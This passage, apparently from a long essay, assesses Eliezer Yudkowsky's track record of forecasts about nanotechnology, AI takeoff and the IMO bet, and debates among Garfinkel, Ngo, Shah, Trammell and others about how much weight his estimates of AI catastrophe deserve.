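In 1999, when he was about twenty, Yudkowsky expected molecular nanotechnology (machines that build things atom by atom) to arrive suddenly and "no later than 2010". He thought people were virtually certain to turn it into a weapon, and that humanity would die out unless someone built a superintelligent AI first. According to Garfinkel, this belief was a substantial part of the reason for founding the institute that became MIRI, which at first aimed to build AGI itself.

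No such machines had appeared by 2010. Yudkowsky was young when he made the prediction, and Garfinkel accepted that raising something so old might be unfair. He counted it anyway because it closely resembles Yudkowsky's present claim that a new technology will very probably kill everyone soon and that almost nobody else sees it. Yudkowsky had also thought hard about the subject, and it isn't clear when he changed his mind. One critic compared citing the prediction to digging up somebody's bad school essay. Garfinkel answered that very few people of that age decide that a technology is about to kill everyone, start an organisation to prevent it and give years of their lives to the work. He granted that this also showed unusual originality and drive.

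The second forecast was about Yudkowsky's own project. In 2001 he expected his small team's AI to "reach transhumanity sometime between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010". That year the institute announced Flare, a programming language for writing the AI, and promised it would solve problems no other language realistically could. Garfinkel wasn't sure that Yudkowsky wrote the announcement. By 2005 Yudkowsky was telling potential recruits that his latest theory of AI might let the institute manage with only a few brilliant people.

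The institute never built an AGI. Garfinkel admitted that he hadn't properly read Yudkowsky's technical papers from these years, but he knew of no promising later work that built on them. Today's most capable systems came from a different method, training very large neural networks on enormous amounts of data.

Yudkowsky stated this forecast less confidently than the first, saying "probably" and giving a range that ran to 2020. This error is still more revealing, because it concerned AI and his own understanding of how to build a mind. His youth is also less of an excuse, since he was in his mid-twenties when he wrote to those recruits. He has since disowned everything he wrote before 2003, including the nanotechnology forecast and the 2001 date but not the later recruiting.

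### A brain in a box in a basement

In 2008 Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson about how advanced AI would arrive. Yudkowsky defended a fast takeoff, a very rapid jump from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human level. He borrowed the phrase "a brain in a box in a basement" for the scenario he tended to picture, in which a small team finds some deep new insights, combines them with published ones, and writes an AI clever enough to reprogram itself. The AI then improves itself repeatedly until it far surpasses people.

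Hanson asked Yudkowsky whether he really meant that the economy might grow by twenty orders of magnitude in a week. Yudkowsky said this sounded wrong, except perhaps at the very end, once the AI had nanotechnology. He expected some years of work to bring the AI to a critical point, after which it would improve by two to six orders of magnitude, and then by more. Garfinkel conceded that twenty was not a considered estimate, but thought even ten orders of magnitude would be an extreme prediction.

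Garfinkel also thought the supporting reasons were weak. Yudkowsky pointed out that a human genome fits in less than a gigabyte, that the brain doesn't look very complicated compared with a computer's operating system, and that a small change in design seems to separate people from chimpanzees. He also noted that natural selection, a simple process, had produced the human mind. Garfinkel accepted that some ten million lines of code might in principle be enough to specify a system that learns to do whatever a person can. But the length of the code doesn't show how much computing power the system would use.

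Hanson had argued that Yudkowsky underrated both computing power and "content", roughly the knowledge a system holds. Progress in the decade after the debate seemed to support Hanson, since it depended on huge quantities of computing power and data. But Hanson hadn't foreseen deep learning either. He praised Cyc, a project whose staff entered common-sense knowledge by hand, which Garfinkel calls a clear dead end. Modern systems need vast content, as Hanson said, but they learn it through a general design, which is closer to Yudkowsky's emphasis. Garfinkel thought Yudkowsky had been more reasonable than Hanson on some points outside the central dispute, and he referred readers to Christiano's comments on how well Yudkowsky's various claims had held up.

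### The 2008 picture in 2026

When Garfinkel wrote in 2022, he thought the basement prediction was very likely to fail. The evidence is now more mixed.

Ideas have mattered a great deal to AI progress. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in what models can do. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetical operations to train, which is less than outsiders had typically guessed. *My picture of the present in AI* attributes perhaps 60 to 80% of overall AI progress to better algorithms, and the rest to bigger training runs and more spending on data.

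Yet 10²⁶ operations are far more than anyone could run in a basement. A top-end chip from 2023 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so one chip would need more than 3,000 years, and ten thousand would need about four months. These figures cover only the training of the finished model. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

Computing power limits how much AI can speed up software progress, because researchers need machines to test their ideas. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli 2026) models software progress as proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times computing power to the power 0.45. If AI multiplied a team's labour by ten and the team had no more machines than before, progress would be about 3.5 times as fast. A hundredfold increase in labour would make it about 13 times as fast, which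 would be a dramatic acceleration but well short of what Yudkowsky described to Hanson.

A basement project becomes more plausible as training comes to need less computation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If that continued for five years, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would shrink to about 1.3 × 10²², which one 2023 chip could finish in five months. For this reason, backslashN (2026) worries in *backslashN's Shortform* that governments may not be able to control dangerous AI by monitoring large computing clusters. But the basement team in this calculation would be reproducing abilities that the leading companies had five years earlier, whereas in Yudkowsky's scenario it gets there before them.

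Some evidence also supports the feedback central to his argument, in which AI speeds up its own improvement. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines OpenAI's figures for how badly 13 of its models predict unseen code, on a logarithmic scale where lower is better. The score fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. Such a sharp change fits Yudkowsky's expectations better than it fits a smooth trend.

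Estimates differ on how much of the recent speed-up comes from AI itself. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) credits AI with about 80% of the past year's acceleration at Anthropic. Tadepalli puts the share below half, because a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy them more computing power. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't easily settle the question.

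Yudkowsky was right to stress insight, and he may prove right about AI improving AI, but he was wrong about the setting in which AI would develop. The leading developers are very large companies with enormous stocks of chips. They are close rivals, and the public was using their products years before anything like a takeoff. An AI that can do all of the research without people might still improve as abruptly as he described, but nobody has built one, so that part of the forecast remains open.

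### Two arguments for danger

Garfinkel's fourth example is Yudkowsky's confidence in his early arguments. Yudkowsky recalls putting p(doom) at around 50% in the early 2010s. Garfinkel thought that the arguments available then couldn't support such a figure, and that Yudkowsky's public writing made them sound close to decisive. Those arguments usually started from a fast takeoff, which would let the first advanced AI overpower everyone before anyone could react. Many researchers later found the case for a sudden takeoff less convincing.

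After the discussion, Garfinkel narrowed this point. He now says only that it was unreasonable to be very confident of a fast takeoff in the early or mid-2000s, because its supporters hadn't yet dealt with many possible counterarguments. When other researchers published some of those counterarguments, a number of people changed their minds. He doesn't claim there is a consensus against fast takeoff. The narrower version is easier to defend in 2026, because Yudkowsky could turn out to be right about takeoff and still have been more confident in 2005 than his arguments justified.

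The fifth example, which is more technical, concerns "coherence arguments". Suppose someone prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and will pay a penny for each swap to something they like better. A trader can lead them in circles and take their money. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose choices between gambles meet a few consistency conditions will act as if maximising the average value of some numerical score. Writers on AI risk used such arguments to suggest that a very capable AI, which wouldn't let itself be exploited, would pursue a goal single-mindedly. Yudkowsky featured one prominently in a 2016 introduction to AI risk.

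Rohin Shah objected that any behaviour maximises some score. A robot that only twitches, for example, perfectly maximises a score that rewards twitching. The theorem therefore can't show by itself that an advanced AI will have the kind of goal that makes it seek power. Garfinkel found the criticism strong and thought Yudkowsky had greatly overrated the argument. Shah and Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, then offered him a more favourable reading of how Yudkowsky had used it. Garfinkel wasn't sure they were right, but said he might drop the example. The example shouldn't count for much against Yudkowsky.

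### Has he reckoned with the misses?

Garfinkel knew that Yudkowsky had disowned his early work. But as Garfinkel remembered it, Yudkowsky's account of those years mainly explains why he took so long to see that an AGI might be dangerous, and doesn't discuss why his forecasts of nanotechnology and AGI were wrong or what that might imply about his forecasts now.

One commenter replied that Yudkowsky had addressed his early forecasts in a later essay, part of which is a comic dialogue. In it he quotes his younger self, "a certain teenaged futurist", who wrote in 1999 that the most realistic date for a self-improving AI to surpass humanity was 2020, and that nanotechnological war would come before 2015. He says the futurist was "plainly and simply wrong in a way that he noticed", and gives him credit for noticing. He also dislikes it when people argue from their own youthful blunders that nobody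 else can do better. The commenter read the passage as Yudkowsky straightforwardly admitting that he had been badly wrong and had not known about cognitive biases, and saying that he would not repeat the mistake.

Yudkowsky does acknowledge the mistake in the dialogue, so the sixth example is weaker than Garfinkel made it. But he presents the mistake mostly as a failure to attach a probability distribution to a date, which hardly anyone around him did in 1999. Garfinkel was worried about a habit of confidently predicting catastrophe, which the dialogue doesn't address.

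Yudkowsky has also become reluctant to name dates. He has called naming particular years "cognitively harmful", and fears that any probabilities he stated would be worse than his intuitions. This may be a sensible lesson to draw from 1999, but it leaves less to check. Jotto complained that people would dismiss such a vague record from a political or financial pundit.

### How much the six examples can show

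Garfinkel warned that a survey not limited to bad examples would surely make Yudkowsky look better, and that there was about a 50% chance he himself would later want to correct something. He defended using only those examples by saying that Yudkowsky was already highly respected and often drew attention to his own successes. One commenter replied that anyone looking for errors in the record of any leading figure in effective altruism would find plenty.

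The objection is right about the counting. A perfectly calibrated person who makes 40 forecasts, each with 95% confidence, should expect two of them to be wrong. We therefore can't infer anything about calibration from two failures without knowing how many other forecasts there were, and Garfinkel didn't count them.

In his second thoughts he explained that the list came from old papers and mailing-list discussions he had read some years earlier to learn the history of the field. He came away thinking that a dramatic and confident belief about technology had guided Yudkowsky's work at every stage of his career, and that each of these beliefs had either proved false or looked overconfident in hindsight. This would be much stronger evidence than a handful of bad guesses, because a person has only a few beliefs of that kind. But he realised he couldn't show that these had been Yudkowsky's guiding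 beliefs, so he called the examples cherry-picked. He regretted not telling readers how he had chosen them.

He conceded that his thesis needed more support, but he still thinks that the record suggests a substantial bias towards drama and overconfidence, and that people should discuss the records of influential thinkers in public.

Garfinkel's thesis compares Yudkowsky with other veterans, but nobody has drawn up a similar list for the moderates, so half of the comparison is missing. Garfinkel said he was making no claim about the quality of his own record. Many of the other veterans made no bold forecasts twenty years ago, and people disagree about whether that should count for or against them.

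### The Olympiad forecast

Yudkowsky has one forecast that anyone can score, and he did better on it than Christiano, the best-known moderate. In November 2021 they discussed whether an AI would win a gold medal by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest of six hard problems for school students. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (February 2022) records that Christiano put the chance at 8% and Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more.

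In July 2025 Google and OpenAI both announced that experimental models had solved five of that year's six problems, just enough for gold. A prediction market on the question resolved to yes, and Christiano confirmed the result.

Christiano had worked out in advance how much the result should change people's relative trust in the two men. Yudkowsky had given an AI winning gold twice as high a probability, so someone who had trusted them equally should now trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano. If no AI had won gold, relative trust in Christiano should have risen by a factor of only 0.92 ÷ 0.84, or about 1.1. But when a commenter objected that a twofold change was far too strong, Christiano agreed that it was unreasonable as a recommendation, since neither he nor Yudkowsky had thought carefully about the question.

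Yudkowsky also still thought gold was unlikely. Another commenter gave it a 30% chance, and one who sided with him believed most people working in deep learning would go higher than 16%. Christiano had also forecast a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, and both systems failed on the sixth problem in 2025. According to Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), that problem was much harder than anything an AI had solved, and the other five were no harder than ones AI could already do.

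The two men had looked for better tests. Yudkowsky named several events he thought more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, such as the world economy doubling within a four-year period before the world ends, or someone spending $10 trillion to train a single model. But they couldn't find anything he thought very unlikely on which they clearly disagreed and which would be settled in time. The Olympiad result is evidence that Yudkowsky judged the pace of AI progress better than Christiano did on one question. It has little bearing on whether a superhuman AI would kill everyone, though Christiano had said that a gold medal might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%.

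### The early warning

Yudkowsky's greatest success was warning about misaligned AI when hardly anyone else did. One commenter compared him to someone who urges people to take nuclear war seriously five years before anyone starts to build a bomb. Garfinkel agreed that this was an important part of the record, and thought he had perhaps passed over it too quickly. In June 2022 Christiano, who rejects near-certainty of catastrophe, listed the points on which he agreed with *AGI Ruin*. Ngo expected many other alignment researchers to accept the list, and called it significant testimony to Yudkowsky's record.

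Yudkowsky said that advanced AI would be dangerous by default, and many experts now think the danger is serious. Few of them put the probability of catastrophe anywhere near 95%, so their agreement supports his choice of subject much more than his estimate.

Yudkowsky's warning has also come true only in the sense that other people now share it. Unlike a gold medal, the catastrophe is not an outcome anyone can check yet. Some people share the warning because of him, so using their agreement as proof of his foresight, and then his foresight as a reason to agree with him, counts the same evidence twice. People such as Hinton, who changed their minds because of what the technology could do, provide better support.

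### Do errors in philosophy count?

In August 2023 the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, a philosophy student and former admirer, published *Eliezer Yudkowsky Is Frequently, Confidently, Egregiously Wrong*. He had noticed that Yudkowsky sounded convincing to him on subjects he knew nothing about, such as quantum physics, but almost always seemed wrong on subjects he did know. He blamed Yudkowsky's reasoning, and deference to Yudkowsky, for many people's near certainty that AI will kill them before they reach forty. He went further than Garfinkel, recommending that laypeople treat Yudkowsky's disagreement with most experts as virtually no evidence.

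He developed three cases. The first concerns philosophical zombies, imaginary beings physically identical to people but without conscious experience. Some philosophers argue that if such beings are possible, consciousness must be something more than physical. Yudkowsky attacked them for believing that consciousness has no effect on anything. David Chalmers, the best-known defender of the zombie argument, told him in a comment that he accepted that zombies are possible but was not committed to that belief. Yudkowsky replied that the first view implies the second.

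The second case is functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky developed with Soares. It tells people to choose as if they were deciding what their decision procedure does everywhere, including in the mind of anyone predicting their choice. The philosopher William MacAskill imagined a nearly infallible predictor who leaves someone two boxes. Taking the right-hand box costs $100. The predictor foresaw that the person would take that box, so she put a bomb in the left-hand one and wrote a note saying so. The theory tells the person to take the left-hand box anyway. People who would do so almost never find a bomb there, but that doesn't help someone who has.

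The third case is Yudkowsky's view that pigs and nearly all other animals are not conscious because they can't reflect on themselves. When a critic pointed out that most experts disagree, Yudkowsky guessed what their evidence would be and dismissed the evidence he imagined. This is the most damaging of the three cases because he was sure about a question of fact without having looked at the research.

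A commenter with a doctorate in the philosophy of consciousness thought that Yudkowsky was far too confident on all three subjects, but that "egregiously" was unfair. The mistake about zombies is subtle, and many philosophers do use zombies, with extra assumptions, to argue for the view that Yudkowsky attacked. Serious philosophers have denied that animals are conscious. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who reviewed the paper on functional decision theory for a journal, rejected the theory but thought the paper might be publishable after revision. Soares and a co-author later defended the theory in the *Journal of Philosophy*, a leading journal in the field.

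Yudkowsky answered only the first points in the essay and declined to go further because it opened with personal attacks before supporting them. The best reply came from a LessWrong commenter who agreed that Yudkowsky is often wrong and often overconfident, and who wanted someone to compile a good-faith record of his predictions, perhaps separated by subject. A person can be poor at philosophy of mind and good at forecasting AI, the subject Yudkowsky has spent most of his career on. Philosophy is also a poor test of anyone's accuracy because its questions rarely get settled.

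Another reader had hoped for a mistake about something concrete, such as carpentry, and Yudkowsky made one in economics. In *Inadequate Equilibria*, he wrote that he had realised from economics blogs that the Bank of Japan was making mistakes that cost trillions of dollars. As proof, he said that Japan's real output had been falling and grew by 2.3% once new leaders adopted the policy he favoured. But output had already grown in 2010 and 2012, before the bank changed governors in 2013, so his evidence was much weaker than he believed.

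A habit of overconfidence probably carries over from one subject to another, even if knowledge may not. Yudkowsky's critics and admirers largely agree that he is overconfident. Ngo thinks he deserves more deference than almost anyone on the general direction of events, but sees a good case that he tends to be overconfident. Scott Alexander, in a piece defending him, called him "overconfident as heck a lot of the time". Yudkowsky's errors outside AI are therefore a reason to discount his stated probability, but his arguments about AI have to be judged separately.

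Bentham's Bulldog said little about those arguments in 2023, because he considered himself out of his depth. He relied on Jacob Cannell, an engineer who disputes Yudkowsky's claim that the brain uses vastly more energy than physics requires. If Cannell is right, machines have less room to outperform brains on the same amount of power. Yudkowsky replied that the brain can't be close to the physical limit, since it has to pump thousands of ions back into place after every signal. Another commenter pointed out that Cannell had claimed only that the gap is smaller than a factor of a million.

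Bentham's Bulldog later reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and argued directly against the case for catastrophe. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, wrote a long rebuttal but praised him for arguing in good faith and thought he had got the most important part right.

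## Should the person who invented an argument get extra weight on its probability?

Richard Ngo downvoted Garfinkel's post, *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, mainly because he thought a list of failed forecasts was the wrong way to judge someone who works on new questions. In the comments, he called a mixed record "the price of entry" for breaking new ground. He thought most people with cleaner records got them by making no big claims, often because they lacked the early insights. He also thought that hindsight makes readers underrate Yudkowsky, since few can imagine how many foolish things they would have said if they had tried to invent the arguments for AI risk themselves.

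Garfinkel accepted that Yudkowsky is unusually innovative, but replied that this doesn't show that his probabilities deserve unusual weight. The community had already decided to take AI risk seriously, he argued, so it now needed to know how likely catastrophe was, and it matters a great deal whether the chance of everyone dying soon is 5% or 99%.

Another commenter gave the example of someone who is 99.9999999% sure that a coin will land heads, and it does. He was right about the coin but has still shown that he reasons badly about probability.

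### What being first shows

Garfinkel pointed out that the first person to take the laboratory-leak theory of covid seriously isn't necessarily the best judge today of whether it is true. He thought people should defer somewhat more to pioneers, other things being equal, since pioneers have had the longest to think. But he also thought that pioneers may want their theory to be true and important, and that they may have been early because they were convinced before the evidence justified it. They have also had fewer chances to show that they can change their minds. Holden Karnofsky, by contrast, publicly dismissed the worry about AI, later came to share it, and wrote an analysis of why he had been wrong. Garfinkel thought this could count as evidence that Karnofsky's future judgement would be good.

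He also thought that Yudkowsky's influence gives people little extra reason to defer to him. If Yudkowsky had written everything but published nothing, and a freak magnetic storm had put the same ideas into his readers' heads, his beliefs would be as reliable as they are now. One commenter objected that Yudkowsky's decision to publish and promote the ideas shows good judgement about what matters, and that many smart people have considered his opinions and agreed with him, which the storm would not have brought about. The first point supports Yudkowsky's choice of subject more than his p(doom), and the value of the second depends on how independently those people judged.

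Another commenter thought Yudkowsky was the best person in the world to listen to on AI risk from about 2004 to 2014, though on reflection they ranked Bostrom slightly higher. They thought Yudkowsky was probably still in the top ten after 2014, but that he has long been overconfident and many people defer to him too much. They suggested moving towards his estimate without adopting it, which would mean concluding that "we're probably doomed" but not that the chance of doom is 99%.

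### Correcting for overconfidence

Ngo wanted something similar. He and Rohin Shah agreed that Yudkowsky is systematically overconfident, and Ngo saw two ways to respond. One is to give him less weight than cautious, better-calibrated people who make few new claims, which Ngo took to be Garfinkel's advice. The other is to correct his estimates for overconfidence and then give the corrected worldview a lot of weight. Ngo preferred the second because he thinks coherent worldviews are rare. Shah replied that a third option is to give weight to Yudkowsky's worldview without correcting it, and that he would be inclined to do this if he weren't an expert on AI. A layperson has no obvious way of knowing how much to correct Yudkowsky's estimates.

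Ngo used arithmetic to argue that the choice makes little practical difference. Shah had asked whether someone should set up an organisation to solve Yudkowsky's health problems, so that he could do more. Ngo assumed that the organisation's value depends mainly on whether a few claims behind Yudkowsky's research are true. If Yudkowsky thinks this 90% likely and Ngo thinks it 10% likely, someone who switched completely from Ngo's view to Yudkowsky's would value the organisation nine times as highly.

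But hardly anyone faces that choice. A more realistic one is between treating Yudkowsky as an average safety researcher and giving him about 30% of the weight after halving his confidence. If every other researcher agrees with Ngo, the second policy gives

0.3 × 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.135 + 0.07 = 0.205,

and the first gives 0.1. The organisation looks about twice as valuable, and Ngo considered a factor of two negligible when the other uncertainties about a grant are so large.

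Shah called Ngo's method "a crazy way to do cost-effectiveness analyses". Suppose one person thinks the supporters of a deworming charity have a 70% chance of being right, and another thinks 50%. Under Ngo's method, their estimates of the charity's value can differ only by a factor of 1.4. The method treats the good a project would do if its supporters were right as given, but people may disagree about exactly that.

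Shah thought a funder should compare two actions instead of valuing one alone. He guessed that Yudkowsky thinks he could reduce the risk by perhaps 10 percentage points if he had more energy and better project management, and that the rest of the field, fully funded, could reduce it by no more than 0.01 points. On those figures, helping Yudkowsky matters a thousand times more than all other alignment work. Shah thought it mattered 10 to 100 times less than that other work, so the two views differ by a factor of 10,000 to 100,000. Ngo doubted that Yudkowsky had ever claimed so much. He also objected to adopting Yudkowsky's opinions one at a time, arguing that a funder who accepts his p(doom) when deciding between pandemics and AI should also take account of his low opinion of what money can achieve in AI.

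Shah's pandemic example relied on a second-hand figure of 99.99% for Yudkowsky's probability of doom. He allowed that people might have misremembered it or that Yudkowsky might have been leaving out "miracles". When Rob Bensinger guessed that Yudkowsky's all-things-considered figure was less extreme, Shah said that this changed his estimate of Yudkowsky's view. Another participant guessed about 95%, and explained the 99.99% figure as the chance of doom if none of Yudkowsky's claims is too pessimistic. Shah replied that the two views would still differ by orders of magnitude at 95%, though by fewer.

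How much the correction matters depends on how someone defers. The table shows this for a funder who would put p(doom) at 50% on her own. It gives her estimated chance of avoiding catastrophe after she defers. That percentage is also the share of its usual value that preventing an extinction-level pandemic keeps.

| How she treats Yudkowsky's figure | If it is 95% | If it is 99.99% |
|---|---|---|
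| Ignores it | 50% | 50% |
| Averages the probabilities, giving his 30% of the weight | 36.5% | 35% |
| Averages the logarithms of the odds, giving his 30% of the weight | 29% | 6% |
| Adopts it | 5% | 0.01% |

If she averages the probabilities, her estimate of the value of pandemic work falls by at most 30%, however extreme Yudkowsky's figure is, so Ngo is right that the exact number hardly matters. If she adopts his figure instead, Shah is right, because mistaking 95% for 99.99% makes pandemic work look 500 times less valuable. Averaging the log odds is also reasonable, but it gives extreme figures much more influence, so anyone who does so has to care whether Yudkowsky is well calibrated.

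### Combining advice

Within a month Ngo had worked out a different way to defer. *Making decisions using multiple worldviews* (Ngo, 2022) argues that people who can't reconcile several worldviews should combine the advice that follows from them and keep the probabilities separate. Ngo uses "worldview" for any set of opinions that can be worked out without consulting another, such as an ideology, a scientific paradigm or one person's outlook.

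The usual approach, which he calls epistemic, is to rate each worldview's accuracy from its record, average the probabilities, and act on the result. He shows how this can go wrong with the example of a student applying to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Suppose that on worldview A she has a 90% chance of admission and a 10% chance of being glad to go, and that on worldview B these chances are reversed. On either worldview, the chance that she gets in and is glad is 9%. If she averages the two worldviews question by question, she gets 50% for admission and 50% for being glad. Multiplying these gives her a 25% chance of both, far higher than on either worldview.

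She could avoid the mistake by averaging the two final answers, both of which are 9%. Ngo anticipates this reply but thinks people usually average question by question. He also thinks final answers are often impossible to average, because worldviews built on different values have no common unit. And if one worldview implies astronomically high stakes, it will dominate every decision.

Under his policy approach, she rates each worldview by how useful its advice has been, works out which decisions matter most according to each, and looks for a plan that follows each worldview on those decisions. He compares this to a parliament in which each worldview has a delegate, with votes in proportion to its weight. In a comment on Garfinkel's post, he had guessed that such a parliament would not move the whole biosecurity budget to AI, but would give Yudkowsky's ideas a share of the curriculum, at least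 for the most promising future researchers.

Overconfidence matters less on this approach. Someone who gives nanotechnology a 90% chance of arriving within a decade will probably recommend the same work as someone who gives it 50%. Ngo concludes that people should judge a thinker's past predictions mainly by whether they were new and pointed in the right direction, and much less by whether the probabilities were exact. A worldview that amounts to "don't believe extreme claims" will produce few wrong predictions, but one or two mistakes could outweigh all its correct ones.

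Shah agreed that splitting resources this way is reasonable, but pointed out that someone still has to choose the weights. Moving Yudkowsky's weight from 0.5 to 0.3 would redirect a fifth of the funder's resources. Ngo replied that in alignment this would change little, since in 2022 the field didn't know how to use more money. Shah answered that the weights also determine how many newcomers the community sends to MIRI's programmes and what it uses its political influence for. So Garfinkel's question remains, now as how many votes to give Yudkowsky. Ngo's answer was 15 or 20%, up from 10% before he thought about it further.

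Ngo would set the weights by the quality of past advice. Shah rated past advice seven out of ten as a guide to someone's future usefulness, but only one out of ten for ease of judging. He gave stated beliefs three for usefulness as a guide and five for ease. Ngo thought Yudkowsky was easy to judge, because the main effect of his advice was that people started technical work on alignment much earlier. Shah also guessed that the effect was positive, but wasn't sure how large it was. Several machine-learning researchers had told him that "that crazy stuff from Yudkowsky" put them off the subject. Without Yudkowsky, Bostrom might still have published *Superintelligence* and Stuart Russell might still have given his talks, and Yudkowsky's forceful rhetoric may have led people to work on the wrong problems.

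Ngo also concedes that the delegates could bargain well only if they understood one another's worldviews, and that people defer because they lack that understanding. He still expects a rough compromise over a few decisions to work better than averaging beliefs, because people find negotiation intuitive.

A LessWrong commenter thought Ngo's policy approach was "totally the wrong direction". The commenter argued that most worldviews consist of a few constraints on how the world works and imply little about anything else, so they rarely conflict. Yudkowsky may have no strong prediction about X or Y alone and still be sure that nobody can have both, which an easy solution to alignment would require. Someone else may believe that a method that solves most problems will solve this one too. Both rules may fit many past cases, but one must fail for alignment. The commenter thought the honest response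 is to admit not knowing which one, and then to study why each has worked so far. In the commenter's view, the parliament skips that study and treats each worldview as a whole, without examining the reasoning behind it. Ngo agreed that examining the reasoning is better when people can do it, and said his proposal was for people who must act before they have managed to.

### Trusting one's own circle

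Philip Trammell, the economist who defended popular disagreement with specialists, has also asked when members of a group like the effective altruists may trust one another more than they trust outsiders. He used to think they never should on contested questions, because such trust had turned other movements into echo chambers.

Trammell starts from a theorem by Robert Aumann. If two people had the same probabilities before they saw any evidence, and it is common knowledge between them that both reason correctly, they can't openly disagree and go on disagreeing. This holds even if one has far more evidence, because each will treat the other's opinion as evidence too. So a lasting public disagreement can't be due only to one side's knowing more. People sometimes say they can safely side with Yudkowsky over Mark Zuckerberg because Zuckerberg hasn't studied the arguments, but Zuckerberg can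 see that Yudkowsky has studied them and is still unconvinced. Trammell thinks that the more of an expert someone considers Yudkowsky, the more evidence both Yudkowsky's alarm and Zuckerberg's failure to share it provide. Similarly, Sikh scholars know the arguments about Sikhism best, but few outsiders take that as a reason to convert.

Insiders may still know how a belief came about when outsiders don't. In Trammell's example, half the population are sceptics who start with a probability of 1/3 for some event, and half are enthusiasts who start at 1/2. A researcher studies the question, with a 1 in 10 chance that her findings justify raising the probability by 1/6 and a 1 in 10 chance that they justify lowering it by 1/6. Otherwise they justify no change. She announces that her probability is 1/2.

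An outsider can't tell whether she is a sceptic who found something or an enthusiast who found nothing. The second is eight times as likely, so he raises his own probability by only a ninth of 1/6, or 1/54. If he is a sceptic, he goes from 33% to 35%. A friend who knows that she used to be a sceptic can raise his by the full 1/6, which takes him from 33% to 50% if he is a sceptic. A friend who knows that she was always an enthusiast shouldn't change his probability at all.

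The test gives a mixed result for Yudkowsky. He founded his institute to speed up AI and came to fear it, which suggests that he learned something. But he was already predicting in 1999 that another technology would destroy humanity, so a high probability of technological doom may be where he started. Karnofsky's move from critic to an estimate of 50% does better, for the same reason that Garfinkel gave him credit. Soares is harder to judge. A commenter under Garfinkel's post noted that Soares entered the field much later than Yudkowsky and agrees with him on a very high p(doom) for much the same reasons. Another replied that anyone who disagreed was unlikely to become the head of MIRI. Most readers can't tell how much Soares changed his mind, though someone who knew him before he joined could.

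Someone objected to Trammell that effective altruists have always been unusually open to possibilities that sound like science fiction, and that the world has been moving toward their views. The objector suggested that their starting point may therefore deserve trust too. Trammell replied that outsiders can see the same record, so a group that gives itself more credit for it than outsiders do needs some reason to think it is the better judge.

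### When the reader can check the argument

Yudkowsky himself has argued that an author's standing should stop mattering once a reader has the argument. In "Argument Screens Off Authority", a short essay on LessWrong, he put this in terms of conditional probability. If C is the conclusion, A is the whole argument, and E is the fact that an expert believes the conclusion, then

P(C | A, E) = P(C | A).

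The rule holds when the expert believes the conclusion only because of the argument. A famous mathematician's word makes a theorem more credible to people who haven't read the proof, but adds nothing for someone who has checked every line. Yudkowsky conceded that in practice nobody can completely stop relying on authority, partly because a good expert is more likely to know about evidence that the argument leaves out.

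Most readers of *AGI Ruin* can check only part of its argument. Whether the argument looks sound to them is weaker evidence than A, so the expert's opinion can still help them judge whether it is sound. Suppose half of all such arguments are sound, and catastrophe has a probability of 80% if this one is sound and 10% if it is flawed. A reader who checks part of the argument never sees a flaw in a sound one, but misses the flaw in 60% of flawed ones. An independent expert, whose mistakes are unrelated to the reader's, endorses 90% of sound arguments and 30% of flawed ones. The inventor endorses nearly all his own arguments, say 95% of the sound ones and 90% of the flawed ones. The table gives the probability of catastrophe each reader should arrive at.

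| What the reader has done | No endorsement known | Independent expert endorses | Inventor endorses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked everything and found it sound | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Checked part and found no flaw | 54% | 68% | 55% |
| Checked nothing | 45% | 63% | 46% |

Yudkowsky's rule describes only the first row. In the other two, the inventor's belief in his own argument is much weaker evidence than an independent expert's opinion, and counts for almost nothing, because he would probably have believed the argument even if it were wrong.

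An inventor can still earn extra weight if his arguments are sound more often than other people's. If 70% of Yudkowsky's are sound instead of 50%, the reader who checked part of the argument should move from 54% to 66%. Ngo's praise for his early insights supports a higher share, and Garfinkel's list of failures supports a lower one. The reader also needs a source for the 80%. She could accept all 43 points in *AGI Ruin* without knowing whether together they justify 60% or 99%. If she takes that number from Yudkowsky too, she is relying on his calibration, the weakest part of his record, even though she has read the argument herself.

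How much a person should check for themselves depends partly on what they plan to do. *Tools for deferring gracefully* says there are too many important questions, from vaccination to the feasibility of safe AGI, for anyone to study them all, so people must defer on most of them. *The problem of graceful deference* ranks Yudkowsky as the best strategic thinker on existential risk from AGI, but blames deference for mistakes that many people made together. A commenter replied that some of Yudkowsky's mistakes had seemed obvious at the time, and that anyone planning a career in AI safety could have become an expert on those questions first.

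## What do the pessimists themselves say about deference?

Some of the harshest complaints about deference in AI safety come from Yudkowsky and people who have worked with him. He thinks deference has left the field with very few people who can find mistakes, including his own. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a former MIRI researcher who agrees that nobody knows how to build AGI safely, thinks it sent too many people into the same kind of work.

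### Yudkowsky's complaint about his readers

Near the end of MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky writes that he worked out the dangers with "the null string as input", meaning that nobody prompted him. He has little hope of getting real alignment work from someone who waited for someone else to persuade them. He wants people who notice lethal difficulties unprompted, but admits he doesn't understand this ability and can't teach it.

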